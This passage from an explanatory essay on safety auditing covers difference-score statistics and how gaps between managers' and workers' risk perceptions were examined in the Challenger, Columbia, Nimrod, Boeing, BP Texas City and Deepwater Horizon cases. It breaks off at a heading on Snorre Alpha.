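The gap is also less reliable than either score. Suppose each score has a reliability of 0.8, meaning that 80% of its variation is real and the rest is error. If the two scores correlate at 0.5, the reliability of their difference is only 0.6.

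Edwards (2001), in *Ten Difference Score Myths*, gives an example of how difference scores can mislead. Many studies measured whether a job had met people's expectations by taking the difference between their expectations and their experiences, and found that this difference was related to satisfaction. When other researchers analysed the two separately, they found that satisfaction depended on people's experiences, regardless of their expectations.

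The remedy is polynomial regression, which Edwards (2007), in *Polynomial Regression and Response Surface Methodology*, explains step by step. Suppose $Z$ is the injury rate. A researcher who uses the gap to predict it is fitting

$$Z = b_0 + b_1(M - F) + e = b_0 + b_1M - b_1F + e$$

where $e$ is random error. This equation assumes that a one-point rise in the managers' score goes with exactly as much extra harm as a one-point fall in the frontline score. Nobody has to assume this, because a researcher can give each score its own coefficient:

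$$Z = b_0 + b_1M + b_2F + e$$

If the gap matters in the way the first equation assumes, $b_1$ will be positive, $b_2$ will be negative, and they will be about the same size. If $b_1$ is near zero, the managers' answers add nothing, and any predictive power in the gap comes from the frontline score. The hospital results on patient safety indicators look more like the second case, although the doubts about noise already mentioned still apply.

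Someone might believe instead that any mismatch is bad, whichever side is more positive. The usual shortcut is to square the gap. The fuller equation is

$$Z = b_0 + b_1M + b_2F + b_3M^2 + b_4MF + b_5F^2 + e$$

and the squared gap is a fair summary only if $b_1$ and $b_2$ are zero, $b_3$ equals $b_5$, and $b_4$ equals $-2b_3$. Edwards writes that data usually fail such tests. The researcher can then plot the fitted equation as a three-dimensional surface and look at how $Z$ changes along the line where $M$ and $F$ are equal.

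He illustrates this with 358 job seekers who rated how much variety a job offered, how much they wanted, and how satisfying they found the job. People were more satisfied when they wanted and got a lot of variety than when they wanted and got little. Squaring the difference would have hidden this, because the predicted satisfaction would be the same wherever the two amounts matched. For safety, the equivalent mistake would be to treat a company where everyone agrees that work is dangerous as no worse than one where everyone agrees that it is safe.

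*How Differences Between Manager and Clinician Perceptions of Safety Culture Impact Hospital Processes* (Richter, Kazley and colleagues, 2017) is the study that comes closest to linking agreement between managers and clinicians with good care. It sorted hospitals into four groups by whether managers and clinicians each rated safety culture above or below the median, then checked how reliably the hospitals gave recommended treatments for heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia. Hospitals did better where both managers and clinicians thought communication was open. For teamwork between units, a high rating from clinicians was enough.

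The study does not report better care at hospitals where managers and clinicians both thought communication was poor. Those hospitals were aligned too, so AHRQ's summary overstates the finding when it describes care as better where the two groups' perceptions were "more aligned".

Sorting organisations into groups also loses information, since a hospital just above the median counts the same as the best one in the country. Edwards notes that dividing a normally distributed difference score into three equal groups reduces the variation it can explain by about 26%, which lowers statistical power as much as discarding about 28% of the sample.

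An auditor also can't rely on people to estimate the gap between executives' and frontline staff's ratings themselves. Edwards reanalysed a study in which people rated how much of something their job offered, how much they wanted, and how far apart the two were. If they had been subtracting one from the other, the first two ratings would have almost fully predicted the third, but they typically explained only 28% of its variation. Auditors should therefore ask engineers what happens on their own teams, then compare the answers with the executives'.

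### The construction companies

The best evidence that the gap itself matters comes from Marín and colleagues, who surveyed 266 workers, 55 supervisors and 32 site managers. No group's safety score had a statistically significant relationship with a company's three-year injury rate. But the gap between workers' and managers' scores did, and companies with larger gaps tended to have higher injury rates. The gap is calculated partly from the workers' score, but that can't fully explain the result, because the workers' score alone did not predict injuries.

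The gap between managers' and workers' scores can easily have a statistically significant correlation with injuries when neither score does alone, if the two scores are weakly related to injuries in opposite directions. Suppose, for illustration, that injuries correlate at +0.25 with managers' scores and −0.25 with workers' scores. With 26 companies, a correlation has to reach about 0.39 to be significant, so neither of these is. If the two scores vary equally and correlate with each other at 0.3, the gap correlates with injuries at 0.42, which is significant. The comparison would then contain information that neither group's answers provide alone. It would suggest that confident managers are a bad sign when their workers are worried.

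Still, the study had only 32 managers across 26 companies, so the "managers' view" at most of them was one person's opinion. A regression with separate coefficients would help show whether both groups' ratings contribute, but 26 companies are few for two predictors and far too few for the five in the fuller equation. The result justifies repeating the study with several hundred companies, but auditors shouldn't yet use it to predict injuries at any one company.

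### Cause, effect and self-report

Even a well-established correlation between safety climate and injuries wouldn't show that one causes the other. A company that buys good equipment and fixes hazards quickly may have both fewer injuries and more satisfied workers, even if the workers' opinion doesn't prevent any injuries. *Associations between safety climate and safety management practices in the construction industry* proposes that climate may be a parallel result of a company's safety practices. If so, an audit could still use climate scores as a sign of injury risk, but a company that tried to reduce injuries by raising its scores might fail.

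Causation can also run in the other direction, since people who have just seen a colleague get hurt are likely to rate safety lower. Hansen and colleagues surveyed staff before most of the readmissions they counted, which helps, but a hospital that was dangerous last year is probably still dangerous this year, so earlier harm may have lowered the ratings. *Exploratory analysis of the safety climate and safety behavior relationship* (2004) concludes that the supposed path from climate to behaviour to accidents is "not as clear cut as commonly assumed". More than twenty years later, *Enhancing hospital safety* still calls for research into whether climate has a causal effect.

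Self-reported outcomes can also mislead. In the fire department study, the same firefighters rated their leaders and reported their own injuries, so anyone in a bleak mood could have made both look worse. Where staff have stopped reporting injuries, the reported rate can look better than the real one. Zohar and Luria's visiting observers and the hospitals' Medicare data avoid the mood problem and reduce the underreporting problem.

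Randomized trials would give stronger evidence. *Discourse-Based Intervention for Modifying Supervisory Communication as Leverage for Safety Climate* (Zohar and Polachek, 2014) describes a trial in which randomly chosen supervisors received two feedback sessions, based on their workers' reports, about how they combined safety and productivity in daily conversation. A control group received none. A similar trial could test whether gaps between executives' and staff's ratings matter. It would survey every level of a large group of companies, give the results to a random half of them, and measure whether executives who learn what their staff think prevent more injuries.

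All these surveys also depend on people answering truthfully. If frontline staff are afraid to, they may give the answers their managers would give, which would hide the gap where it is largest. A survey can also miss safety problems, as one did on the Norwegian oil platform Snorre Alpha before a gas blowout in 2004.

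## What have accident investigators learned by comparing levels?

Unlike researchers who rely on questionnaires, accident investigators can also ask people to explain their answers and check the explanations against records and wreckage. Their best-known comparison of levels followed the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of the two solid rocket boosters, and hot gas had leaked through. President Reagan appointed a commission to investigate that included the physicist Richard Feynman.

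### One in 100 or one in 100,000

Feynman's *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, opens with estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew, which ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. If the managers were right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

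Feynman collected these figures piecemeal. For the boosters, he relied on Louis Ullian, a safety officer who had to decide whether the shuttle should carry explosive charges so that ground control could destroy it if it fell towards a city. Ullian had looked up nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights and found 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Allowing for improvements since then, he estimated the chance of failure at about 1 in 100. Senior people at NASA told him it was 1 in 100,000 and that he didn't need the charges.

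Feynman then wondered whether only the boosters had this problem. He asked NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center for a couple of engineers who worked on the shuttle's main engines, without any managers (Feynman, 1987). Managers came anyway, with a 123-page presentation. After two hours, when they had covered 20 pages, he asked whether engineers and managers disagreed about the engines too. A middle manager named Lovingood said of course not, since he had trained as an engineer himself.

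Feynman asked everyone to write down the probability that the engines would cause a flight to fail. The three engineers all wrote about 1 in 200. Lovingood wrote that he could not quantify it. When Feynman pressed him, he said he was 100% confident, then added "minus epsilon", and finally put epsilon at 1 in 100,000.

Writing the answers down mattered because the engineers had to commit to theirs before they heard their manager's. If Feynman had gone around the table starting with Lovingood, the engineers would have had to contradict their manager out loud.

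His appendix gives a wider set of estimates for the engines:

| Source | Chance that the engines cause a mission to fail |
|---|---|
| Independent engineer consulting for NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |
| Engineers at Marshall | 1 in 300 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer | 1 in 10,000 |
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |

These figures don't divide neatly by level. The estimates from Rocketdyne's engineers were much closer to those of NASA's managers than to the independent engineer's, so people's employer may have mattered as much as their rank. The evidence is also limited, because only four people at Marshall wrote down answers and Feynman's two accounts give different figures for Marshall's engineers.

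Documents would have shown part of the disagreement. Ullian's study of the risks conflicted with a 1985 NASA safety analysis, which stated that the probability of success on a crewed flight was "necessarily very close to 1.0". But Feynman cites no document containing the engineers' estimates for the engines. Those estimates seem to have been opinions that nobody had asked for or written down.

The engineers' higher estimates were much more accurate. NASA flew 135 shuttle missions and lost two shuttles. If the risk on each flight had been 1 in 100,000, the chance of losing two or more would have been about one in a million. At 1 in 100, it would have been about 40%. However, the engineers at Marshall gave their estimates after watching a shuttle explode, which may have made them more pessimistic.

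Feynman made another comparison at the Kennedy Space Center that is closer to what an auditor would do. Mr Lamberth, who was in charge of assembling the boosters, told him that workers had ignored the manual while squeezing a booster back into shape. Lamberth said that he had admonished them, and that workers weren't what they used to be. Feynman went to see the workers, whose foreman said that they had followed the manual and that he had never heard of any admonishment. The manual did tell them to tighten a nut at that point, and whoever wrote it probably hadn't realised that this would push the pressure past the limit.

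Neither the interviews nor the manual would have been enough alone. Lamberth's account made the workers look careless, and the manual looked fine to anyone who had never used it. The workers had also noticed other problems and thought of fixes, but they had to report everything in writing, and many weren't good at writing memos.

### When engineers and managers agree

The commission's report suggested that managers under pressure to launch on time had ignored their engineers. The sociologist Diane Vaughan began with much the same theory. In *Theorizing disaster* (2004), she explains how she came to reject it after years of work in an archive of more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents. She also used transcripts of 160 interviews by government investigators and interviewed many of the main participants herself.

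Vaughan found that managers and engineers had agreed for years that the boosters were safe enough to fly. Whenever a flight damaged the O-rings, engineers treated the damage as a possible sign of danger, analysed it, and reclassified it as an acceptable risk. The next successful flight made that decision a precedent, and over time they accepted more damage. She calls this the normalization of deviance. The engineers who later opposed the Challenger launch had written the risk assessments.

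Several documents that seemed to show engineers warning managers looked different in context. The commission reported that a NASA technician, Leon Ray, had called the booster design "unacceptable" in 1977. Ray had written that making no change to the design was unacceptable, and he later joined the team that changed it. In 1985 Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the company that made the boosters, warned of a "catastrophe". That was NASA's official term for the worst category of failure, and it applied to more than 700 parts of the shuttle. The waivers that angered the commission were signed, recorded exceptions that NASA's rules allowed after an extra review.

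By Vaughan's account, almost everyone at each level would have told an auditor in 1985 that the O-ring damage was an acceptable risk. Open disagreement began the night before the launch, when engineers worried about the cold. Even then, only seven of the 15 working engineers on the conference call opposed launching. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, the engineers lacked the data to persuade the managers.

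Some evidence points to conflict. Feynman describes engineers writing letters with phrases like "HELP!" and "RED ALERT", but nothing happened. When Vaughan sent her draft to the people she had interviewed, Boisjoly objected that she made them "sound like puppets". The others made mostly minor factual corrections.

Vaughan has the better evidence on how NASA made its decisions, because she traced nearly a decade of them, while Feynman had a few months. But his findings are compatible with most of hers. He also complained that NASA kept loosening its standards because earlier flights had survived. And if both consider the risk acceptable, an engineer who thinks the engines have a 1 in 200 chance of destroying the shuttle can sign the same form as a manager who thinks the chance is 1 in 100,000. The form would show that both accepted the risk without showing how large each thought it was.

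An auditor is therefore more likely to hear disagreement by asking "How many times in 1,000 would this go wrong?" than by asking "Is this risk acceptable?" People tend to answer the second question by repeating the official conclusion, but they can disagree in answering the first without accusing anyone of breaking a rule.

### Concerns that stopped on the way up

NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, seventeen years after Challenger. A piece of insulating foam hit Columbia's left wing during launch in January 2003, and the shuttle broke up while returning to Earth on 1 February, killing all seven of its crew. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes how engineers' worries about the foam weakened or disappeared as they passed up to the managers in charge of the flight.

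Engineers at two NASA centres exchanged emails about what the damage might do during landing, but the emails did not reach the Mission Management Team, which was making the decisions. A group assessing the damage briefed other staff for 40 minutes, after cutting the briefing to fit the schedule. At the management team's own meeting, it became a three-minute item. The group disclosed only at the bottom of a slide that the foam was hundreds of times larger than anything in the test data behind its analysis. The board described this kind of shrinkage as information getting "rolled-up".

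Engineers and managers made three separate requests for pictures of the shuttle in orbit. The board's report, extracted on Spaceflight Now, also lists at least eight "missed opportunities" to discover the damage. After managers refused the damage group's request, its engineers had to prove that the shuttle was in danger without the evidence the pictures might have provided.

Much of this was on record in emails and in tapes of the management team's meetings, on which the board heard the leader rush towards the conclusion that there was no safety issue. A reviewer with access to all of this could have pieced together a good deal of the story without interviewing anyone. The formal record was less informative, because NASA's main problem database included only foam strikes that somebody had declared to be "anomalies", which hid how often they happened.

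The board writes that both engineers and managers had gradually come to treat foam strikes as normal before the Columbia accident, much as Vaughan says of the O-rings. The leader of the management team had also privately doubted the official reasoning. In an email during the flight, she called the argument for launching after an earlier foam strike "lousy". It would therefore be wrong to describe Columbia as a simple case of worried engineers and complacent managers.

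The Shuttle Independent Assessment Team had already reported in 2000 that communication through the program's hierarchy was "structurally limited, both upward and downward". An audit that compared levels might well have found the same thing, and that finding could have been just as easy to ignore. It would have been more useful to identify a particular warning, who sent it and where it stopped.

### An aircraft that everyone thought was safe

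The Nimrod Review of 2009 examined an accident in which people at different levels seem to have made the same mistake. On 2 September 2006 an RAF Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the review, writes in *Leadership & culture, principles & professionalism, simplicity & safety* (2013) that fuel had leaked and ignited on an exposed hot pipe. He was outspoken about a military culture of "paper safety", according to Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’*.

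The Nimrod had a safety case, a set of documents meant to show that it was safe to fly. The *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* called it "riddled with errors" and concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the accident. The report blamed a "widespread assumption" that the Nimrod was "safe anyway". People who already believe an aircraft is safe will tend to treat its safety case as a formality. An auditor who asked those involved whether the Nimrod was safe would have heard yes at every level.

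Comparing levels might still have helped in another way. In a later speech, Haddon-Cave (2017) listed "lack of vital operator input" among the faults of such safety cases, along with audits that examined only the process. An auditor could have asked the people who wrote the safety case which crews and mechanics they had consulted, then asked crews and mechanics whether anyone had consulted them. The answers would have exposed a weak document even if nobody knew about the hot pipe, although finding the pipe itself required someone competent to inspect the aircraft.

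### Techniques an auditor can borrow

Vaughan's most useful technique was to reconstruct a decision from the accounts of everyone who took part in it. She used documents to identify the people involved in each decision about the boosters. Then she compared their testimony with records of what they had done at the time, and combined them into a single chronology. For the night before the launch, she used the transcripts of all 34 participants.

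The result surprised even the participants. They had joined the call from three places, and each knew only what had happened in their own room and what people had said on the line. Neither NASA nor the booster company had ever brought them together to work out what had happened.

An auditor could do the same with the default setting at the invented AI developer. She would start with the access log and the software change that switched the setting on, and list everyone who requested or approved the change, used the model early, ran the test or signed a waiver. Then she would ask each of them what they knew on each date. Her findings would be much more useful than if she asked the whole company whether testing comes first.

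The order of questions also matters. In the transcripts Vaughan read, people had described the decisions chronologically, and she kept these accounts whole rather than splitting them by topic because the sequence showed why each step had seemed reasonable. This is a good reason to let people tell the story in their own way before asking anything specific. Someone who is asked "Were you worried about the missing test?" learns what the auditor cares about, and may remember more worry than they felt.

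Interviews work better once the auditor knows enough to ask specific questions. Vaughan waited until 1992, six years into her research, to interview five key NASA managers, because she expected them to repeat their public testimony unless she could ask something new. Those first interviews lasted four to eight hours each. Even a specific question can be misunderstood when people pass it down a hierarchy. Feynman asked NASA how quickly cold O-ring rubber springs back, meaning within fractions of a second. One subordinate passed the question to the next, and the answer he received described the rubber's behavior over several hours.

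Investigators should also interview people separately. Government investigators interviewed each Challenger witness alone, and nearly 60% of those witnesses never testified before the commission, so an auditor relying only on the public hearings would have missed them. When a manager insists on sitting in, as at Marshall, written answers are a reasonable second best, although employees may still worry that the manager will read them.

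### Keeping testimony apart from blame

People tell investigators less when they expect to take the blame. At Kennedy, Feynman phoned the makers of a thermometer that had given odd readings on the morning of the launch, and they "suddenly clammed up". After he explained that NASA had not followed the manual and that he only wanted to know how this affected the readings, they helped him correct the numbers.

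Some countries write this separation into law. In Canada, a witness's identity and statement to the Transportation Safety Board (TSB) are privileged. The TSB (2018) says this is meant to encourage people to speak frankly "without fear of reprisal". Nobody may knowingly pass a statement on unless the law allows it or the person who made it agrees in writing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board held public hearings but took some testimony off the record because it wanted frank statements about the safety of the whole shuttle program.

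Secrecy prevents outsiders from checking statements, and it can protect a company as well as its staff. *Aviation Incident and Occurrence Reporting and the Issue of Pilot Confidentiality* (1992), from a Canadian inquiry into an airline crash, describes a dispute over notes that Air Ontario's flight safety officer made when he phoned five of the airline's pilots. Both the pilots' association and the airline, whose own conduct was under investigation, argued that the notes were confidential.

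The Nimrod Review, by contrast, publicly named the people it held responsible. Pennington, in *Normalisation of Deviance*, regards this as proof of the review's independence, even though it sat on Ministry of Defence premises, used some of the ministry's staff and had no statutory powers. Naming people can be fair, and families may reasonably demand it, but it gives later witnesses good reason to consult a lawyer before they speak.

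An auditor can reduce the conflict by using confidential interviews mainly to find leads. If an engineer tells her about the default setting, she can check the access log and cite it in her report without revealing who told her to look. This works badly for pressure from a boss, which may leave no record. In those cases she can report only what several people told her independently, and a small team may still guess who they were.

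### The organisations nobody investigates

Accident investigators already know the outcome, and this affects which evidence they collect. Vaughan found that the Challenger commission called the seven engineers who had opposed the launch but none of the colleagues who had supported it, which made the disagreement look like one between engineers and managers. The commission also examined risk charts only for the boosters, where the phrase "acceptable risk" looked reckless. Vaughan found the same phrase on the charts for other parts of the shuttle.

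Even a perfectly fair investigator would examine only organisations where something went wrong. Suppose that 5 companies out of 100 have a serious accident, and that investigators find a large gap between levels at all 5. Their reports would be the same whether 10 or 80 of the other 95 companies had such a gap too. If 80 did, a company with a gap would have a 6% chance of an accident, barely above the overall rate of 5%, but if only 10 did, the chance would be 33%.

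Feynman found a gap between engineers and managers over the space shuttle's boosters and a similar gap over its engines, but none over its avionics (the computers and the equipment connected to them). A booster failure destroyed Challenger, but the engines never destroyed a shuttle in 135 flights. Three systems are far too few to support a general conclusion, but the engines show that a gap can exist for years without a disaster.

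Engineers also won some arguments at NASA. The booster engineers who opposed the Challenger launch had previously delayed another launch by two months. A study of how disagreements lead to accidents should include such cases, because they might show why engineers win some arguments and lose others.

A proper comparison group would include organisations with similar hazards and a similar amount of dangerous work, chosen without regard to whether they had an accident. Researchers would ask each level the same questions and decide in advance what counts as a gap. The people judging the answers shouldn't know which organisations had accidents. If 80% of organisations with accidents had a large gap and 40% of the others did, a study would need about 23 of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

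Timing is the hardest part, because interviews after an accident are nearly useless for this purpose. By then, everyone at the organisation remembers the past differently. Researchers would have to interview people beforehand and wait. If 1 company in 100 has a disaster each year, following 100 companies for five years would capture only about five disasters, so a realistic study would have to count smaller incidents too. Researchers could also compare decisions inside one organisation. They could choose 30 launches at random, including those that go well and those that somebody stops, and interview people at each level about every launch before anyone knows how it turns out.

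## Can interviews across levels find trouble before an accident?

Without such a study, the best evidence comes from a few companies where outsiders questioned people at several levels while the aircraft, refineries or rigs were still in use. Most of these reviews followed one accident or near miss and came before another, so none is a clean test. A review of Boeing is the most useful because it examined documents, surveys and interviews side by side.

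### Three teams at Boeing

After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, Congress ordered an expert review of how the company manages safety. The 24 panel members came from NASA, airlines, unions, universities, other manufacturers and the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). They started in March 2023, and the FAA published their report, *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*, in February 2024.

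The "authorization" in the title lets more than 1,000 Boeing employees, called unit members, inspect parts, approve designs and witness tests on the FAA's behalf. Boeing pays them, but they have to be independent of the company while they act for the FAA. The panel had to judge whether they could be independent. It also reviewed Boeing's safety management system, the procedures a company uses to look for hazards, decide what to do about them and check that its fixes work.

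One team analysed more than 100 procedures and policies. A second studied seven surveys by Boeing and two of its unions. A third held more than 250 interviews over 11 weeks, each lasting at least an hour. The interviewees ranged from line workers to senior executives and a board member, and some were FAA staff.

On paper, the safety management system matched the international and American frameworks, and the FAA had accepted it in 2020. The findings that went beyond this came from different places:

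| Source | What the panel found |
|---|---|
| Documents | Boeing had no detailed procedure for deciding which business decisions affect safety, and no written process to ensure that pilots' safety concerns got a proper response whoever was in charge. |
| Interviews and union surveys | Many employees did not know about the safety management system or the safety culture programme, or what they were for. |
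| Interviews | Staff doubted that Speak Up, the internal reporting system, was really anonymous. Some unit members described changes in their bosses' behaviour and reassignments they hadn't asked for. |
| Interviews with FAA staff | FAA managers had sometimes made agreements with Boeing that overruled their own oversight team and the unit members without consulting them. |
| Documents and interviews | Some engineers had new supervisors on paper but still reported to the old ones, and the written procedures still described the old structure. |
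| Data that Boeing did not supply | Boeing gave the panel no measures of whether its steps to protect unit members' decisions were working. |

The interviews revealed most about how employees report concerns. Boeing's policy named Speak Up as a preferred channel, but employees told the panel that they would rather go to their managers, and the panel could not verify that managers recorded and resolved these concerns systematically. A manager who set someone's pay might also have to investigate that person's report, which made some staff hesitate to report. Boeing had reorganised the management of unit members to protect them, and the panel thought this had helped but still saw room for retaliation through salaries and furlough rankings.

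Documents alone also exposed faults, including some in priorities, which companies seldom write down. The panel calculated from Boeing's notice to shareholders that product safety accounted for about 4% of executives' annual bonus award for 2022, a more precise answer than any interview with an executive would have produced.

The findings about what staff knew are weaker evidence of danger. The panel reported that most employees lacked "skillful awareness" of concepts such as Just Culture (roughly, treating honest mistakes fairly), but some of them could still point to things they did every day that fitted the concept. A mechanic who has never heard the programme's name can still do what it is meant to encourage, such as reporting every cracked part.

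### What the Boeing panel could not show

The panel begins its summary with a "disconnect" between senior management and everyone else on safety culture. A cross-level audit is meant to find this kind of gap, but the panel did not publish how many people it interviewed at each level or how their answers differed. None of its 27 findings compares executives' answers with workers' answers. Readers therefore have to trust the panel that the disconnect existed, and they can't tell how large it was.

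Boeing also had some influence over the evidence. It arranged the logistics of the interviews, and some interviewees said company lawyers had briefed them. Panel members signed confidentiality agreements with Boeing and the FAA, which kept proprietary material out of the report and stopped them from using assistants. Some members felt that employees treated the interviews as an audit rather than a chance to collaborate. Such pressure would normally make people sound more positive, so the complaints they still made deserve more weight. However, the panel included officials from unions that represent Boeing's workers, and it wrote its criteria for judging the answers only after the interviews. It reviewed no other manufacturer, so nobody knows whether staff elsewhere would have done better.

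On 5 January 2024, ten months into the panel's work, a door plug (a section that fills an unused exit) blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. Nobody died. Federal investigators found that factory workers had removed the plug for a repair without making the required record, and that the aircraft left the factory with four bolts missing. The panel's findings about reporting and confusing procedures broadly fit this event, but they would not have led anyone to that aircraft. To get closer, an interviewer would have had to ask mechanics how often they opened something up without recording it.

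Two days after the report came out, the FAA gave Boeing 90 days to write a plan for fixing its quality problems and told it to take the panel's findings into account. Boeing delivered the plan in May 2024. The FAA had also capped 737 MAX production at 38 a month. That year it also issued a rule requiring aircraft manufacturers to have safety management systems.

In September 2025 the FAA proposed fines of about $3.1 million for violations between September 2023 and February 2024, when the panel was still at work. It alleged that a Boeing employee had pressured a unit member to sign off on a 737 MAX the member had judged non-compliant, so that Boeing could meet its delivery schedule. The allegation supports what unit members had told the panel about interference. Later that month the FAA let Boeing resume issuing some airworthiness certificates itself, and in October it raised the production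 cap to 42 aircraft a month. These decisions show that the FAA had more confidence in Boeing's production, but only new interviews would show whether unit members now find it easier to refuse a signature.

### Managers and operators at five BP refineries

A review of BP's American refineries did publish answers by level. In March 2005, an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people and injured more than 170. On the advice of the US Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, BP set up and paid for an outside panel led by former Secretary of State James Baker (Merritt, in *Statement from Carolyn W. Merritt, Chairman and CEO, U.S. Chemical Safety Board*). The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker Panel, examined process safety at all five refineries. Process safety means preventing leaks, fires and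 explosions rather than slips and falls.

At the refineries, the panel's staff interviewed 360 hourly workers and contractors and 349 managers, supervisors and professionals. The panel also interviewed more than 30 managers above refinery level, including BP's chief executive. BP's lawyers stayed out of the workers' interviews but sat in on those with senior refinery managers and corporate managers. The panel believed that both groups were candid, but the managers may have spoken less freely with a company lawyer in the room.

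An anonymous survey avoided that problem. It had 65 statements, and 7,451 of 10,298 employees and contractors (72%) completed it. One statement was that workers "sometimes work around process safety concerns rather than report them". The shares who agreed were:

| Refinery | Operations managers | Operators | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toledo | 23% | 44% | 21 |
| Whiting | 32% | 45% | 13 |
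| Texas City | 45% | 50% | 5 |
| Carson | 32% | 29% | −3 |
| Cherry Point | not given | 25% | – |

Managers and operators at Texas City largely agreed that people worked around problems. The refinery had the worst answers at both levels, but an auditor who ranked the refineries by the gap between the two levels would have put it among the least worrying.

The gap at Texas City was wide on a different statement. Only 7% of operations managers agreed that process safety came second to production in their own work group, compared with 33% of operators. The wording probably explains much of the difference. Managers can agree that "workers" take shortcuts without criticising themselves, but they are partly responsible for production targets. Auditors who want to find a gap should therefore ask managers about things that managers control.

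The widest gaps were at Toledo, where 54% of operators but only 12% of operations managers disagreed that management put a high priority on process safety through actions rather than slogans. Workers told interviewers that tight budgets left equipment unrepaired. Many managers knew that workers thought this, but said that maintenance was sound and that its budget had grown every year since 2002. The Baker Panel treated the dispute as a sign of distrust and poor communication, but an auditor could also test the workers' claim by comparing the list of overdue repairs with the budget.

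Even at Cherry Point, the refinery with the best culture, 98% of operations managers but only 80% of operators felt able to influence process safety policy. Positive answers can also mislead. Cherry Point's staff were generally the most positive of the five refineries, and interviewees described the workforce as a family. But the panel's technical consultants found that the refinery had gone longer between tests of its relief valves, which release dangerous pressure, than its own procedure allowed. Some managers quickly rejected this conclusion, although a BP audit team had raised similar concerns in 2002. The panel worried that success had made them overconfident.

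The timing of the Texas City interviews complicates the comparison between workers and managers. The panel's staff interviewed hourly workers in January and February 2006, while the refinery was shut down, and managers in May, during a careful restart. Managers were more hopeful, but they were describing a later period. Many of them agreed with the workers that, in the years before the explosion, production had come before safety and maintenance had been underfunded.

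### The warnings Texas City already had

All of this came after the explosion. A study that the refinery commissioned from a consultancy, the Telos Group, is a better test of early detection because Telos reported in January 2005, two months before the explosion. Telos interviewed more than 100 people and surveyed many more. According to the plant manager's summary, Telos found that responsibilities for safety were unclear and sometimes conflicting, that training was inadequate, and that people were worried about the condition of the equipment. It also found that the site had paid more attention to safety in the previous two years.

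Other reviews had reached similar conclusions. In 2002 BP's own assessors had been seriously concerned that a major incident could happen because so much flammable material was escaping. The refinery's business plan for 2005 listed as a key risk that the site "kills someone in the next 12-18 months". After accidents at BP's Grangemouth refinery in Scotland in 2000, a company task force had found that cost pressure discouraged staff from asking the right questions, and that "eventually staff stopped asking".

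Interviews found trouble at Texas City before the accident, and managers knew about it. The refinery had tried to improve its safety culture, but the Baker Panel judged its plans largely ineffective. Two months was very little time to repair an old refinery, though BP had had years to act on earlier warnings.

BP mistakenly took a decline in worker injuries as a sign that its refineries were also controlling the risk of explosions. A refinery can prevent falls well and still leave its pressure valves untested. The National Academies' *Macondo Well Deepwater Horizon Blowout* (2012) explains that large accidents can have causes mostly unrelated to those that programmes against everyday injuries address.

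### Five weeks before Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig that BP was leasing from Transocean, killed 11 people and started an enormous oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. Two reviewers from Lloyd's Register, a company that inspects ships and industrial equipment, had been aboard from 12 to 16 March. They held focus groups and individual interviews with at least 40 Transocean workers, according to a summary of New York Times reporting by the law firm Parker Waichman LLP. Energy Voice reports that Transocean had ordered the review after "a series of serious accidents and near hits". The review covered four rigs and Transocean's Houston offices.

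Workers told the reviewers they often saw unsafe behaviour and that people did not carry out the company's plans properly (*Workers on Doomed Rig Voiced Concern About Safety* (2010)). Some said equipment was unreliable because managers put drilling ahead of maintenance. According to an extract published by the Society of Environmental Journalists, one worker said the nine-year-old rig had never been in dry dock and added, "We can only work around so much." Across the four rigs, nearly 40% of workers thought the company usually investigated problems only to assign blame.

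Sources disagree about the review's best-known figure, the share of Deepwater Horizon workers who feared reprisals for reporting problems. Energy Voice puts it at about 54%, compared with 43% across all four rigs, while the presidential commission's report on the spill, *Deep Water* (2011), puts it at 46%. The two figures add up to 100%, so one source may have mistakenly given the share who did not fear reprisals. If the sample was only about 40 people, the difference between this rig and the others could also be due to chance. By either figure, around half the crew feared reprisals.

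The review was also partly reassuring. According to the commission, the reviewers considered the rig fairly strong in many core aspects of safety management. They also noticed how much attention the crew was giving to well control (keeping oil and gas from surging up the well), which failed in April. This may have been because oil and gas had entered the well on 8 March, four days before the reviewers arrived. A short visit soon after a scare can easily find people being more careful than usual.

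The reviewers also warned that crews might believe they knew about every hazard when they probably didn't, and this proved to be their most relevant finding. On the day of the explosion, BP and Transocean staff misread a pressure test that showed the well was not sealed. They seem to have believed their own explanation for the odd readings, so it is hard to say whether a less fearful crew would have stopped the job.

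Later findings gave more support to the complaints about maintenance. The U.S. Coast Guard (2011) concluded that poor maintenance, inadequate training and bypassed alarms and shutdown systems had kept the crew from shutting down the well once it blew out. But a general complaint about maintenance does not identify the part that is about to fail, and Transocean's managers would have had only 35 days to find it even if they had believed every complaint.

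Transocean had heard some of this before. British inspectors examined four of its North Sea rigs in 2009 and praised its training, but they also found a culture of "discipline, blame and zero tolerance", according to SHP's *Blame culture prominent on Transocean rigs*. Time (2010) dates their warning to two months before the explosion. In December 2009 oil and gas flowed up a well onto another Transocean rig in the North Sea until the blowout preventer, a set of emergency valves, stopped the flow. The company also did not fully pass on what it had learned from this to workers elsewhere, according to the Los Angeles Times' *BP, Transocean faulted over preventive efforts in gulf spill* (2012).

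When the workers' comments became public, a Transocean spokesperson replied that the rig had gone seven years "without a single lost-time incident or major environmental event" (Aubrey Daniels International's *Employees Have Spoken…Fear and Failed Leadership Prove Disastrous in Safety*). BP had made the same mistake at Texas City, and Transocean's reply was even less convincing because its own staff had just said they were afraid to report things.

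### A favourable survey on Snorre Alpha

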